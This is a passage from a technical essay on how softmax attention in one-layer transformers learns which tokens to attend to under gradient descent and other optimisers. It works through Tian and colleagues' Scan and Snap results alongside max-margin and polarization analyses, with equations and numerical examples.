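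Suppose that "flooded" appears with "river" (0.35), "the" (0.35), "water" (0.25) and "money" (0.05), and "lent" with "loan" (0.35), "the" (0.35), "money" (0.25) and "water" (0.05). The overlap is 0.476, just under the limit of one half. "Water" is by definition a common token, but its logit initially rises, about a tenth as fast as that of "river". It starts to fall later, when "the" has lost much of its attention and the overlap has dropped below 0.385. Training first favours "water" as a useful sign of "flooded", while there are other shared tokens to push down, and then suppresses it as a source of confusion.

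The two-way split into distinct and common tokens ignores how often a token occurs with each next token. A token that occurs 999 times with "flooded" and once with "lent" counts as common, just like "the". In a large body of text, nearly every frequent token occurs with more than one next token, so very few would be distinct in the strict sense. The equation for the logits covers the cases in between, but the theorems describe only the extremes. *JoMA*, by Tian and colleagues, replaces the split with a graded score.

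Experiments on sentiment classification also suggest a gradual transition. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer attention model on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. A token's attention score tended to increase with the difference between the shares of its occurrences in positive and negative reviews. Their model also learns its token embeddings, which can affect which tokens attention favours. In *Focus and Dilution*, attention with trained embeddings first favours the most frequent token, the opposite of what Theorem 2 predicts for a token like "the".

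### Why rarer tokens are dropped first

All distinct tokens gain in their logits, but their attention weights have to sum to one, so they also compete with each other. Theorem 3 gives the outcome for any two distinct tokens $l$ and $l'$ of the same next token. The ratio of their speeds is

$$\frac{dz_l/dt}{dz_{l'}/dt} = \frac{f_{nl}^2}{f_{nl'}^2} = \frac{P(l|n)^2\, e^{2z_l}}{P(l'|n)^2\, e^{2z_{l'}}}.$$

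The factors $\gamma$ and $\xi_n$ have dropped out, so the relation between the two logits does not depend on how fast training proceeds. Moving everything about $l$ to one side and integrating from zero gives

$$\frac{1 - e^{-2z_l}}{P(l|n)^2} = \frac{1 - e^{-2z_{l'}}}{P(l'|n)^2}.$$

Let $R$ be the ratio of the attention on $l$ to the attention on $l'$. The last equation is equivalent to

$$R(t)^2 - 1 = \big(R(0)^2 - 1\big)\, \chi_l(t), \qquad \chi_l(t) = e^{2 z_l(t)}.$$

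Tian and colleagues call $\chi_l$ the growth factor of token $l$. It starts at 1 and increases as the logit rises.

If "river", "rain" and "mud" have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio of "river" to "mud" starts at 2. When the growth factor of "river" reaches 10, $R^2 - 1$ has risen from 3 to 30, so the ratio is $\sqrt{31} \approx 5.6$. The ratio of "river" to "rain" starts at 1.33, so $R^2 - 1$ rises from 0.78 to 7.8 and the ratio reaches about 3.0.

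The logits in each row of $Z$ still sum to zero, which also determines the logit of "the" and hence all the attention weights. The table shows them for the "flooded" class.

| Growth factor of "river" | river | rain | mud | the | river : rain | river : mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.60 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 2.96 | 5.57 |
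| 100 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 8.88 | 17.35 |

"The" drops out first. "Mud" loses attention from the beginning, while "rain" holds its share for a while because it gains some of the attention that "the" loses, and then declines too. "Mud" falls to a tenth of the attention that "river" gets when the growth factor reaches 33, and "rain" does so only at 127. The growth factor multiplies the starting value of $R^2 - 1$, which is larger the rarer a token is compared with the leader, so the rarest tokens fall behind soonest. Tian and colleagues describe this as scanning, in which attention drops the distinct tokens in order, from low to high co-occurrence with the query token.

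Attention drops "rain" and "mud" even though their logits keep rising, because the growth law limits how high those logits can go. The logit of "rain" stays below 0.41 and that of "mud" below 0.14, however large the growth factor of "river" becomes. Only the logit of the most frequent distinct token has no upper limit. If two distinct tokens are equally frequent, $R^2-1$ is zero and stays zero, so attention doesn't drop either in favour of the other.

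The growth law gives the order of events but not their timing. For the most frequent distinct token, Theorem 3 adds limits that depend on the accumulated push $B_n = \eta_Z \int \xi_n\, dt$:

$$e^{2 f_{nl}^2(0)\, B_n} \;\le\; \chi_l \;\le\; e^{2 B_n},$$

provided that all common tokens are falling. For "river", the lower limit is $e^{1.07 B_n}$. How far attention gets therefore depends on whether $\xi_n$ lasts. In this small example, a growth factor of 10 would take extremely long to reach, because the push comes entirely from the overlap and fades as "the" loses attention.

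The law applies only to comparisons between distinct tokens of the same next token, so a frequent token does not necessarily gain attention. "The" could be the most frequent token in both classes and still lose attention.

### Initial logits act as a prior

So far all logits started at zero. If they start elsewhere, the growth law still holds, with the initial ratio

$$R(0) = \frac{P(l|n)\, e^{z_l(0)}}{P(l'|n)\, e^{z_{l'}(0)}}$$

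and with $\chi_l$ measuring growth since the start. The sign of $R^2 - 1$ never changes, so whichever distinct token has more attention at the start keeps the lead. A higher initial logit can therefore make up for a lower frequency. For "rain" to beat "river", its logit has to start at least $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29$ higher. "Mud" needs an advantage of 0.69. Tian and colleagues call this the initial value acting as prior information. They note that a fixed bonus for certain positions, which some models add to the attention logits, would have the same effect.

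In a real model, the initial logits are random and scatter around zero. Each attention head starts from different random values, which Tian and colleagues suggest is one reason for having several heads. One head might settle on the first, third and fifth most frequent tokens and another on the three most frequent, so together they capture more combinations than one head could.

The larger the initial logits, the more variety this produces. If they are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, "rain" starts ahead of "river" in about one head in four. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it does so in only one in fifty. The choice is close to random for tokens with similar frequencies, but the initial logits rarely outweigh a clear difference in frequency.

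The suggestion treats heads as separate copies of the one-head model. In a real layer, the outputs of all heads add up to one prediction, and the heads learn from the same remaining error. Once one head relies on "river", using it in the other heads reduces the error less. This could make the heads differ more than their random starts alone would, but the one-head equations do not cover this effect.

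### What a direct connection from the query token changes

Because *Scan and Snap* omits the direct connection from the query token to the output, it gives an odd result when there are several query tokens. If "river" also occurs in sequences that end in "boat sank", it occurs with two next tokens, "flooded" and "sank", and counts as common. The overlap between these classes lowers the logit of "river" for the query token "bank", even though "bank" alone is enough to rule out "sank".

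With that connection, usually called a residual connection, the output weights can tell "bank" sequences from "boat" sequences by the query token alone. Tian and colleagues estimate that in this case $\beta_{nn'}$ becomes roughly

$$f_n^\top f_{n'} + 1$$

for two classes with the same query token, and stays at $f_n^\top f_{n'}$ otherwise. Since overlaps are small, the classes with the same query token dominate. What matters then is whether a token is distinct among the next tokens that can follow the current query token. "River" is distinct in this local sense for "bank", whatever happens after "boat".

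The local definition is much more plausible for natural text. It also strengthens the push on attention. With an overlap of 1/30, the new $\beta$ is about 30 times the old one.

But this is an estimate, not a theorem, and Tian and colleagues leave the full analysis to later work. Adding the same query embedding to two mixtures makes them much more alike. In the "bank" example, the overlap after rescaling rises from 0.03 to 0.52, above the limit of 0.5 for two classes. The weak-correlation condition behind Theorem 1 therefore fails in the case of interest. *JoMA* restores the connection but uses different assumptions.

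### Why a small dataset makes common tokens look distinct

Whether a token is distinct depends on its true probabilities, but the training data are only a sample. Suppose a token is equally likely to occur with the next token "flooded" or "lent". If it occurs $r$ times in the training data, independently each time, the chance that it occurs with the same next token every time is $2^{1-r}$. For five occurrences that is 1 in 16, so about 625 of 10,000 such tokens would look distinct by accident. With ten occurrences each, about 20 would. Tian and colleagues conclude from their theory that large datasets suppress such spurious tokens.

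The problem grows with vocabulary size. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) considers $V$ tokens that carry no information about a two-way label, and calls a token spurious if a simple word-counting classifier still gives it a weight above some threshold in favour of one label. The expected number of spurious tokens is at least $V(1-\Phi(\gamma/\sigma))$, where $\gamma$ is now the threshold, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weight and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 uninformative tokens and a threshold of two standard deviations, the expected number is at least 228. In the paper's experiments, most spurious tokens also influenced the predictions of deep learning models.

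The growth law somewhat protects against attention favouring a token that looks distinct only by accident, because such a token is usually rare. A token that makes up 0.4% of the "flooded" contexts would rise about 10,000 times more slowly than "river". The error is more likely when the next token is rare in the training data. If only three training texts contain "bank flooded" and all three mention the same town repeatedly, the town's name is both distinct and frequent, and attention will favour it.

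*Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) comes closest to an experimental check. The researchers gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels and trained only the final attention weights of an otherwise fixed model. Attention sometimes selected irrelevant tokens that happened to fit a wrong label. On some datasets, including CIFAR-10 (images) and TREC (questions), the model fitted smaller training sets more closely. This is the expected direction, although wrong labels are a different source of accidental patterns from the chance co-occurrences that Tian and colleagues have in mind.

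Tian and colleagues also suggest that prior knowledge could help suppress spurious tokens without more data, but leave the idea to future work. Such knowledge could, for example, be built into the initial logits. If the town's name makes up half of the "flooded" contexts and "river" 40%, starting the name's logit a little more than 0.22 below the logit for "river" would be enough to keep the name behind "river".

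## Why the attention pattern nearly stops changing

The growth law gives the order in which attention drops tokens, but how much attention those tokens lose depends on the accumulated push $B_n$. Theorem 4 of *Scan and Snap* estimates how $B_n$ changes over time. $B_n$ grows without limit, but after a certain point it grows so slowly that attention appears to stop changing. Tian and colleagues call this late period snapping.

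### A good fit removes the signal

Let $u$ be the lead of the correct next token, meaning its output score minus the score of any wrong token. In this model all $M-1$ wrong tokens have the same score, so the correct token has probability

$$p = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M - 1}.$$

Each class comes up in one training step out of $K$, and a step increases the lead in proportion to the remaining error $1-p$. The speed factor $\gamma$, which multiplies every change in the attention logits, also depends on $u$ and $p$. For a large vocabulary,

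$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{\eta_Y}{K}(1-p), \qquad \gamma = u\,(1-p).$$

The factor $u$ makes $\gamma$ grow at first, and the factor $1-p$ makes it shrink later.

The exact solution for the lead satisfies

$$e^u - 1 + (M-1)\,u = \frac{M \eta_Y t}{K}.$$

At first the $(M-1)u$ term dominates and the lead grows linearly, with $u \approx \eta_Y t/K$. Later the exponential term dominates and the lead grows only logarithmically, with $u \approx \ln(M\eta_Y t/K)$.

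### Solving the equation for the common token

Theorem 4 assumes that all next tokens share one query token and that there is a single common token, such as "the". Let $z$ be its attention logit, starting at zero, and let $\rho$ be the initial overlap between any two classes. As "the" loses attention, the overlap shrinks to about $\rho e^{2z}$. The push $\xi$ contains the overlap twice, once in the coefficient $\beta$ and once in the product of the two mixtures. This gives

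$$\xi = K\rho^2 \gamma\, e^{4z}, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -\eta_Z\, \xi.$$

Since $B$ is the integral of $\eta_Z \xi$, it equals $-z$, the amount by which the common token's logit has fallen. Moving $e^{4z}$ to the other side and integrating gives

$$e^{-4z} = 1 + 4K\rho^2\, \eta_Z \int_0^t \gamma\, dt'.$$

The error $1-p$ appears both in $\gamma$ and in the growth of $u$, so it cancels when $u$ replaces time as the variable. The integral of $\gamma$ is then $K u^2/(2\eta_Y)$, and

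$$B = -z = \frac14 \ln\!\Big(1 + 2K^2\rho^2\, \frac{\eta_Z}{\eta_Y}\, u^2\Big).$$

(The formula in the paper omits a constant, so its $B$ does not start at zero.)

Once the second term in the brackets is much larger than 1, $B$ grows like $\tfrac12 \ln u$, so it grows like $\tfrac12 \ln t$ while the lead grows steadily and like $\tfrac12 \ln\ln t$ afterwards. The upper limit on the leading distinct token's growth factor, $e^{2B}$, grows in proportion to $t$ before the transition and to $\ln t$ after it.

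The shrinking error explains only part of this. If the overlap stayed at $\rho$, $B$ would be proportional to $u^2$ and would still grow like $(\ln t)^2$ late in training. It grows like $\ln \ln t$ because attention to "the" also makes the classes overlap, and attention can't learn without that overlap.

### When the transition happens

Tian and colleagues put the transition at

$$t_0 \approx \frac{2K \ln M}{\eta_Y}.$$

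The correct token needs a lead of about $\ln M$ to match the combined weight of its $M-1$ competitors. The lead initially grows by $\eta_Y$ every $K$ steps, so reaching that level takes about $K \ln M/\eta_Y$ steps. The factor of 2 ensures that the exponential term has overtaken the linear one.

With $K = 10$ next tokens, $M = 1000$ tokens in the vocabulary and an output learning rate of 0.5, the formula gives $2 \times 10 \times 6.91/0.5 \approx 276$ steps. This is only the leading term, which the full expression multiplies by a correction factor that slowly approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows. The factor is 1.32 here, which moves the transition to about step 365, and it is still 1.24 for a vocabulary of 50,272.

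The table follows the equations for this case, with an attention learning rate of 0.5 and an initial overlap of 0.01.

| Step | Lead $u$ | Probability of the correct token | Speed factor $\gamma$ | Fall in the common token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 113 | 5.4 | 0.18 | 4.4 | 0.12 |
| 158 | 6.9 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 276 | 8.6 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
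| 10,000 | 13.1 | 0.998 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The change is gradual, although Tian and colleagues call it a phase transition. The speed factor peaks at step 113, well before $t_0$, and then declines. When the overlap is this small, the logit at first falls roughly in proportion to $t^2$ and follows the logarithm only later.

Nothing in the table converges. The gradient never reaches zero, and the lead and the logit keep moving. But the lead doubles between steps 50 and 100, whereas doubling it from its value at step 365 takes until about step 1.7 million. On any practical training run, the pattern would look final. (Where it would end up after unlimited training is a separate question.)

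### How much the theorem proves

The proof of Theorem 4 is exact for the two equations above, but those equations are approximations. Tian and colleagues describe the step that leads to them as a qualitative estimate. The estimate assumes that there is a single common token and a single query token, and that the common token makes up only a small part of each mixture.

It also treats the length of the attention mixture, before rescaling, as constant. This is reasonable only while attention has barely narrowed. In the earlier example with "river", "rain" and "mud", that length rises from 0.55 to 1.35 by the time the growth factor of "river" reaches 10. The push depends on the inverse fourth power of the length, so the approximation overstates it by a factor of about 37 at that point. Attention should therefore slow down even more than the theorem predicts.

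Theorem 4 is also off by a factor of $K$ if the classes are alike. The changes in a row of $Z$ add up to zero, so the distinct tokens of all $K$ classes together gain what the common token loses, and those of any one class gain only $1/K$ of it. In the two-class example, "the" fell about twice as fast as the three distinct tokens of either class rose in total. Theorem 4 equates the gain within each class with the whole fall because the approximation drops the sum over classes. Restoring the sum still gives $\ln t$ followed by $\ln\ln t$, but with ten next tokens the leading token's logit rises by at most about a tenth of the common token's fall. The transition time is unaffected, since it depends only on the output weights.

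### What the learning rates should do

The formula for $B$ leads to three predictions.

The attention pattern nearly stops changing sooner when the output weights learn faster. In the example, the leading-order transition time is 1,382 steps at an output learning rate of 0.1 and 276 steps at a rate of 0.5.

Raising the output learning rate $\eta_Y$ while keeping the attention learning rate $\eta_Z$ fixed also leaves attention more spread out, because the output weights remove most of the error before attention has moved far. In the formula, the ratio $\eta_Z/\eta_Y$ shrinks, while the lead grows only slightly. This holds after the transition, but early in training the effect is the opposite, because $B$ then depends on the product $\eta_Y\eta_Z t^2$, and informative output scores give attention a faster start.

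Raising both rates by the same factor makes attention sparser at a given step. In gradient flow, this is equivalent to training for longer and doesn't change the value of $B$ at the transition. The predicted gain late in training is therefore small. Doubling both rates at step 10,000 raises the lead from 13.1 to 13.8, which adds at most 0.026 to $B$.

Tian and colleagues checked the first two predictions by solving the equations numerically, with $K = 10$, $M = 1000$ and a fixed attention learning rate of 0.5. When the output weights learned more slowly, the transition came later and the growth factor was larger, as expected. But this check only tests whether the formulas follow from the equations. Its settings also fall outside the weak-correlation condition, which allows at most five next tokens for a vocabulary of 1,000.

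### Experiments with gradient descent

The smallest training experiment had two classes and 30 tokens. Ten tokens occurred in both classes, and each class had ten distinct tokens of its own, with steadily increasing probabilities. Tian and colleagues trained the tables $Y$ and $Z$ directly, starting from zero, on sequences of 128 tokens. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, where each step combines a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples with part of the previous steps.

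With both learning rates at 1, attention became sparse and concentrated on the most probable distinct tokens. Raising the output learning rate to 10 made training converge faster and kept attention more spread out. Both results agree with the theory, even though the experiment used ten common tokens and a vocabulary of 30, which is far from what the theorems assume.

Tian and colleagues also measured attention entropy on a larger synthetic dataset, with more query tokens and next tokens, averaging over ten random seeds. Entropy over the distinct tokens is low when attention sits on only a few of them. It fell as the attention learning rate rose. With that rate fixed, entropy increased with the output learning rate, but only once the ratio of the two, $\eta_Y/\eta_Z$, exceeded about 2. They attribute this threshold to the assumption that the output weights learn much faster than attention.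 The predicted increase therefore did not appear when the two parts learned at similar speeds, which is how most models are trained.

They also trained models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the ordinary matrices. In one-layer and three-layer models, attention in the lowest layer became sparse and eventually froze. The learning rate stayed constant throughout, so a falling learning rate cannot explain the freeze. In the one-layer models, average attention entropy on validation text was lower after training with a higher learning rate, across five random seeds.

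These runs give the theory only limited support. They used a single learning rate for all weights, so they could not test what happens when the output weights learn faster than attention. An attention pattern that looks frozen could also have several explanations, including true convergence.

### When the task requires sharp attention

In Theorem 4, the attention pattern changes more and more slowly because the output weights can fit the data without sharper attention. Each class already has its own mixture of tokens, which is enough to tell the classes apart. The slowdown follows a different law when the correct output depends on sharp attention.

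In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) studied a small model with two softmaxes. The first selects among eight value matrices, much as attention selects among tokens, and the second predicts one of 128 outcomes. They trained the model to imitate a fixed model of the same design whose first softmax was extremely sharp. The output layer stopped changing, but the logits of the first softmax kept growing, roughly in proportion to $t^{1/3}$.

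The reason is that on some inputs the two best options are nearly tied. Large logits settle most choices, but the softmax still splits its weight between options that are close enough. Let $\beta$ now stand for the size of the logits. The share of inputs where the weight is still split falls like $1/\beta$, and so does the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\beta$ then falls like $1/\beta^2$, and solving $d\beta/dt \propto 1/\beta^2$ gives $\beta \propto t^{1/3}$. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same exponent for a single output softmax.

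Under this law, doubling the logits takes eight times as much training, which is slow but still much faster than the growth in Theorem 4. The logarithmic slowdown therefore depends on how much the task still benefits from sharper attention once the output weights have learned their part of the task, and is not a general property of softmax attention.

### Adam and sign descent

When Tian and colleagues repeated the two-class experiment with Adam, attention settled on different subsets of the distinct tokens depending on whether both learning rates were 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Their theory does not predict this. Under gradient flow, changing both rates together would change only the speed of training, and attention would settle on the most frequent distinct tokens each time.

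Theorem 4 relies on small gradients producing small steps. With Adam, step size depends much less on gradient size, because Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Researchers often study sign descent as a simpler stand-in for Adam. It moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only for the direction.

If sign descent were applied to the exact equations of *Scan and Snap*, it would raise the logits of all distinct tokens equally and lower the common token's logit. Attention to "the" would still fall, but the ratio of attention on "river" to attention on "mud" would stay at 2, because the preference for frequent tokens comes from the size of the gradient, which sign descent ignores. The slowdown would also disappear, because the logits would keep moving at a constant speed. Neither the growth law nor the transition time therefore carries over, though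 this does not explain why training with Adam selected particular subsets.

The most detailed proof for sign descent on attention concerns a different task. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, trained separate query, key and value matrices and kept the output layer fixed. Each input pairs a signal token, which determines a yes-or-no label, with a token of strong random noise.

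The value matrix picks up the noise first, within two steps in the example run. Attention stays almost even until about step 40. The noise token's attention to the signal then shrinks exponentially, while the signal token still splits its attention evenly. The training loss is still substantial at the end of this stage and falls exponentially afterwards. In the proof, the signal token's attention also shifts to the noise, but only after the training loss is small. A good fit nearly stops attention from changing in Theorem 4, but not under sign descent, because the steps stay the same size.

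The resulting model classifies new examples poorly. Each noise token is practically unique to one training example, so it is an extreme case of a token that looks distinct by accident. In experiments with Adam, Li and colleagues saw nearly the same stages, except that one late sign change in the query weights did not occur. They suspect that Adam's momentum is the reason. On images of handwritten digits with added noise, both Adam and sign descent gave a higher test loss than gradient descent. The theory is weak evidence about language models because it covers only two-token inputs with two labels and its data model is modeled on images.

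Other optimisers also remove the dependence on gradient size. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2024) divides each gradient by its length to make the attention weights grow faster. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (2024) shows that the step size can slow this growth again. When the output layer is trained too, its analysis uses steps with an extra factor of $1/(t+1)$, and the attention weights grow more slowly.

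The optimiser Muon also takes steps whose size does not depend on the size of the gradient. Wu and colleagues proved explicit bounds on the loss of a one-layer transformer trained with Muon, and on how clearly its attention separates the correct token from the others. But they trained the output weights first, on single-token contexts, so the result does not cover the case where output weights and attention train together and each reduces the error left for the other.

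In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Muon's advantage over Adam came mainly from the value and output matrices of attention and from the feedforward layers, not from the query and key matrices. If the competition described above also occurs under Muon, faster learning on the output side would make attention stop changing earlier. No theorem yet covers that case. Even for Adam, the proofs in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) apply only to linear models, and the paper lists self-attention as future work.

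## Where attention ends up if training continues indefinitely

In *Scan and Snap*, attention slows almost to a stop but never stops changing, which leaves open where it would end up after unlimited training. In most of the models that researchers have solved, all attention ends up on a single token per input, but in some cases it stays spread over several tokens permanently.

### Why the attention weights keep growing

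Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied a binary classifier. They kept the output weights and key vectors fixed and trained only the query vector $q$, which all inputs share.

Each token then has a fixed score, which measures how strongly the model would favour the correct label if that token had all the attention. The model's output is the average of these scores, weighted by attention. It can reach the highest score only if all the weight is on the highest-scoring token, but the softmax gives every token some weight as long as the logits are finite. If some direction of $q$ gives the best token of every input the highest logit, lengthening $q$ in that direction brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value, but no finite $q$ attains it. The length of $q$ can therefore grow without limit, and its direction remains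 to be found.

### The widest margin

For a query vector of length one and a choice of one token per input, the margin is the smallest amount by which a selected token's logit exceeds any other token's logit in the same input. If $q$ has length $R$ and its direction has margin $m$, no other token gets more than $e^{-Rm}$ times the attention of the selected one. When $R$ is large, the direction with the largest margin therefore leaves the least attention on unselected tokens.

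To find this direction, one can require a gap of at least 1 everywhere and look for the shortest vector that achieves it:

$$\min_q \|q\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad q^\top (k_{i\alpha_i} - k_{it}) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every input } i \text{ and every } t \neq \alpha_i.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the selected token of input $i$, $k_{it}$ is the key vector of token $t$, and the factor $\sqrt d$ is left out. The margin is one divided by the length of the solution. This optimization problem is the one behind the support-vector machine, a classical method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. In attention, the gap lies between the selected token and the other tokens of the same input.

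Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that the direction of the best $q$ of each length approaches the maximum-margin direction for the highest-scoring tokens as the length grows. Gradient descent does not always approach this direction. Their proof that it does so from any starting point covers only a single input whose tokens, apart from the highest-scoring one, all have equal scores.

### When training selects a second-best token

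In an example based on one of theirs, a single input has three tokens with two-dimensional key vectors. The best token has key $(-0.1, 1)$ and a score of 2, the second-best has key $(1, 0)$ and a score of 1, and the worst has key $(0, 0)$ and a score of 0.

The shortest vector that separates the best token from the other two is $q = (-0.099, 0.990)$, which points from the origin toward the best token. The gap is exactly 1 to the token at the origin and 1.10 to the second-best token, so only the token at the origin limits the margin.

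The vector $(1, 0)$ separates the second-best token from the others in the same way, with gaps of 1 and 1.1. Again, only the token at the origin limits the margin. Tarzanagh and colleagues call a selection locally optimal if every selected token has a higher score than the tokens that limit its margin. The second-best token meets this condition because the better token is too far away to limit its margin.

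Gradient descent provably converges to a locally optimal direction if it starts close enough to that direction with a long enough $q$. If it starts at $q = (30, 0)$, the token at the origin initially gets $e^3 \approx 20$ times as much attention as the best token, so the gradient mostly lowers attention to the origin token and hardly raises attention to the best one. Under gradient flow, the second coordinate of $q$ never reaches 1, while the first grows without limit, and attention ends up entirely on the second-best token. If training starts at $q = (0,0)$ instead, attention is even and the first step points directly toward the best token.

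*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to self-attention, where the query comes from an input token and a matrix $W$ replaces $q$. For almost every dataset, some $W$ separates the best tokens from the rest if the embedding dimension is at least as large as both the number of training inputs and the sequence length minus one. In experiments with random data, gradient descent found the best selection more often as the dimension grew, approaching 100% of the time. Language models train on vastly more sequences than they have embedding dimensions, so the separation guarantee does not cover them.

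The same paper shows that merging the query and key matrices, as most of the theory does, can change the limit. In the margin problem, the length of a merged $W$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When the matrices are separate, the length is instead the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours low-rank matrices. The proof covers only the best solution of each length, but gradient descent behaved the same way in the experiments. An analysis that trains the table $Z$ directly can therefore predict the right tokens but the wrong final proportions between the logits.

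### A priority graph of tokens

These results assume that every input has one best token. In text, the same context can have several continuations, so no single choice fits all the training data. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* analyzes this case for a model that predicts by copying, so the next token must already occur in the input. With the model's fixed output weights, the loss is the negative logarithm of the total attention on that token's copies. This loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

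The limit depends on a separate graph for each query token. Each training sequence that ends in that query token adds arrows from the next token to every other token in the input. One token has priority over another if arrows lead from the first to the second, directly or through other tokens, with no way back. If arrows lead both ways, the two tokens have equal priority. Groups of equal tokens are called strongly connected components in graph theory.

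Suppose every training sequence consists of "Ann", "Bob" and "called", with "called" as the query token. In this model, the query token can also attend to itself. The next token is "Ann" in three quarters of the sequences and "Bob" in the rest. "Ann" and "Bob" have arrows to each other and to "called", so they have equal priority, and both have priority over "called".

Attention then does two things:

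- It drops the lower-priority token. The margin problem now requires equal logits for "Ann" and "Bob" and a gap of at least 1 to "called". With orthogonal embeddings of length one, the shortest solution for the three logits is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, -\tfrac23)$. Training multiplies this solution by a factor $C$ that grows without limit.
- It mixes the equals. The loss is lowest when "Ann" and "Bob" get attention in proportion to how often each comes next, 0.75 to 0.25. This takes a logit difference of $\ln 3 = 1.10$, which stays finite.

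After long training, the logits are therefore approximately

$$C\,(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, -\tfrac23) + (0.55, -0.55, 0).$$

At $C = 5$, the attention weights are already 0.748, 0.249 and 0.003. The paper calls the two parts hard retrieval and soft composition.

If "Bob" were the next token only in sequences without "Ann", there would be no arrow from "Bob" to "Ann". "Ann" would then have priority over "Bob", and "Bob" over "called", so attention would end up entirely on "Ann" in any sequence that contains it. But a single training sequence with both names and "Bob" as the next token would complete the cycle. Some attention would then stay on "Bob" however long training continued, because the mixture comes from the data.

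In 100 small random datasets, the attention weights had a correlation of about 0.987 with the predicted direction after 4,000 steps of normalised gradient descent. With squared loss or less restricted output weights, training sometimes reached local solutions instead. The copying condition also excludes much of ordinary prediction, including the earlier example where "river" helps predict "flooded" even though "flooded" isn't in the context.

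### When values and attention train together

With fixed output weights, attention selects a token because that token has a better score than its neighbours. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) showed that attention can become one-hot even when the task does not favour any token. In the paper's model, each token has its own trainable attention logit and value vector. Any value vector could learn to give the right output, so attention spread evenly across the tokens can fit the data as well as one-hot attention.

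The loss is logistic, and the correct answer corresponds to a fixed direction, here of length one. Let $v_i$ be the part of token $i$'s value vector that points in this direction, $z_i$ its logit, $b_i$ its attention weight, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \varepsilon\, b_i, \qquad \frac{dz_i}{dt} = \varepsilon\, b_i \Big( v_i - \sum_j b_j v_j \Big).$$

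The paper's main text has a minus sign in front of both right-hand sides. This must be a misprint, because with minus signs training would increase the loss, and the step-by-step derivation in the appendix gives plus signs.

To see why tokens drift apart, compare any two of them, $i$ and $j$. The average in the second equation cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}(v_i - v_j) = \varepsilon\,(b_i - b_j), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{-z_j} - e^{-z_i}\big) = \frac{\varepsilon}{A}\,(v_i - v_j),$$

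with $A = \sum_l e^{z_l}$. If all logits start at zero and token $i$ has a slightly higher value, its lead in value gives it a lead in attention, which in turn widens its lead in value. Neither gap can close again, so the order of the tokens never changes. Varre and colleagues call this repulsion. The token with the highest initial value ends up with all the attention, even if its lead was tiny and came from random starting weights.

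The process is slow because the error $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the values improve, so the total push, $\int \varepsilon\, dt$, grows only like $\ln t$. The main theorem proves that the attention on every other token falls at least as fast as $1/\ln t$, and a lemma in the appendix strengthens the bound to $1/(\ln t)^2$.

With only two tokens, one can solve the equations almost completely. Let $D$ be the lead in value and $z$ the leader's logit, so that the other token's logit is $-z$. The two gap equations then combine into

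$$(e^z - e^{-z})^2 = D^2 - D(0)^2.$$

The loser's attention is therefore about $1/D^2$ once $D$ is large, and $D$ grows like $\ln t$. If the values start at 0.05 and −0.05, the loser's attention drops to 10% at about time 300, to 1% at about time 460,000, and to 0.1% at about time $10^{15}$.

With squared loss, attention still shifts toward the leader but stops at a mixture, because the model can hit its target exactly with finite weights, the error shrinks exponentially, and the total push is finite. In the two-token case, with a target of length one and values that start at zero, attention that starts at 60% to 40% ends at about 64% to 36%. Anything that slows the fit prolongs the push. When Varre and colleagues made the regression problem harder for gradient descent, attention became sharper.

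The result also depends on the softmax. The repulsion comes from subtracting the average, which makes tokens compete. Sigmoid attention computes each token's weight separately, so tokens don't compete, and in the experiments attention did not become one-hot with either loss. Linear normalisation divides each logit by the sum of all logits. It keeps the competition but is usually too weak to produce a one-hot limit, though squaring the logits before dividing can be enough.

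To test the effect in a transformer, the researchers trained a model with one layer and one head to classify sequences in which any single token is enough to determine the label. Spreading attention across the tokens would have worked just as well and been safer. A single swap of the most attended tokens between two sequences with different labels could easily reverse the softmax model's prediction. The effect gradually disappeared with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. The researchers suggest that the same mechanism helps produce attention sinks in language models, where a head puts most of its attention on one token, often the first.

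The proof requires the gradient to point along one fixed direction throughout training. Next-token prediction has many targets that pull the same value vectors in different directions, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. In the regression experiments, attention still became sharper when this condition failed.

### A maximum margin under squared error

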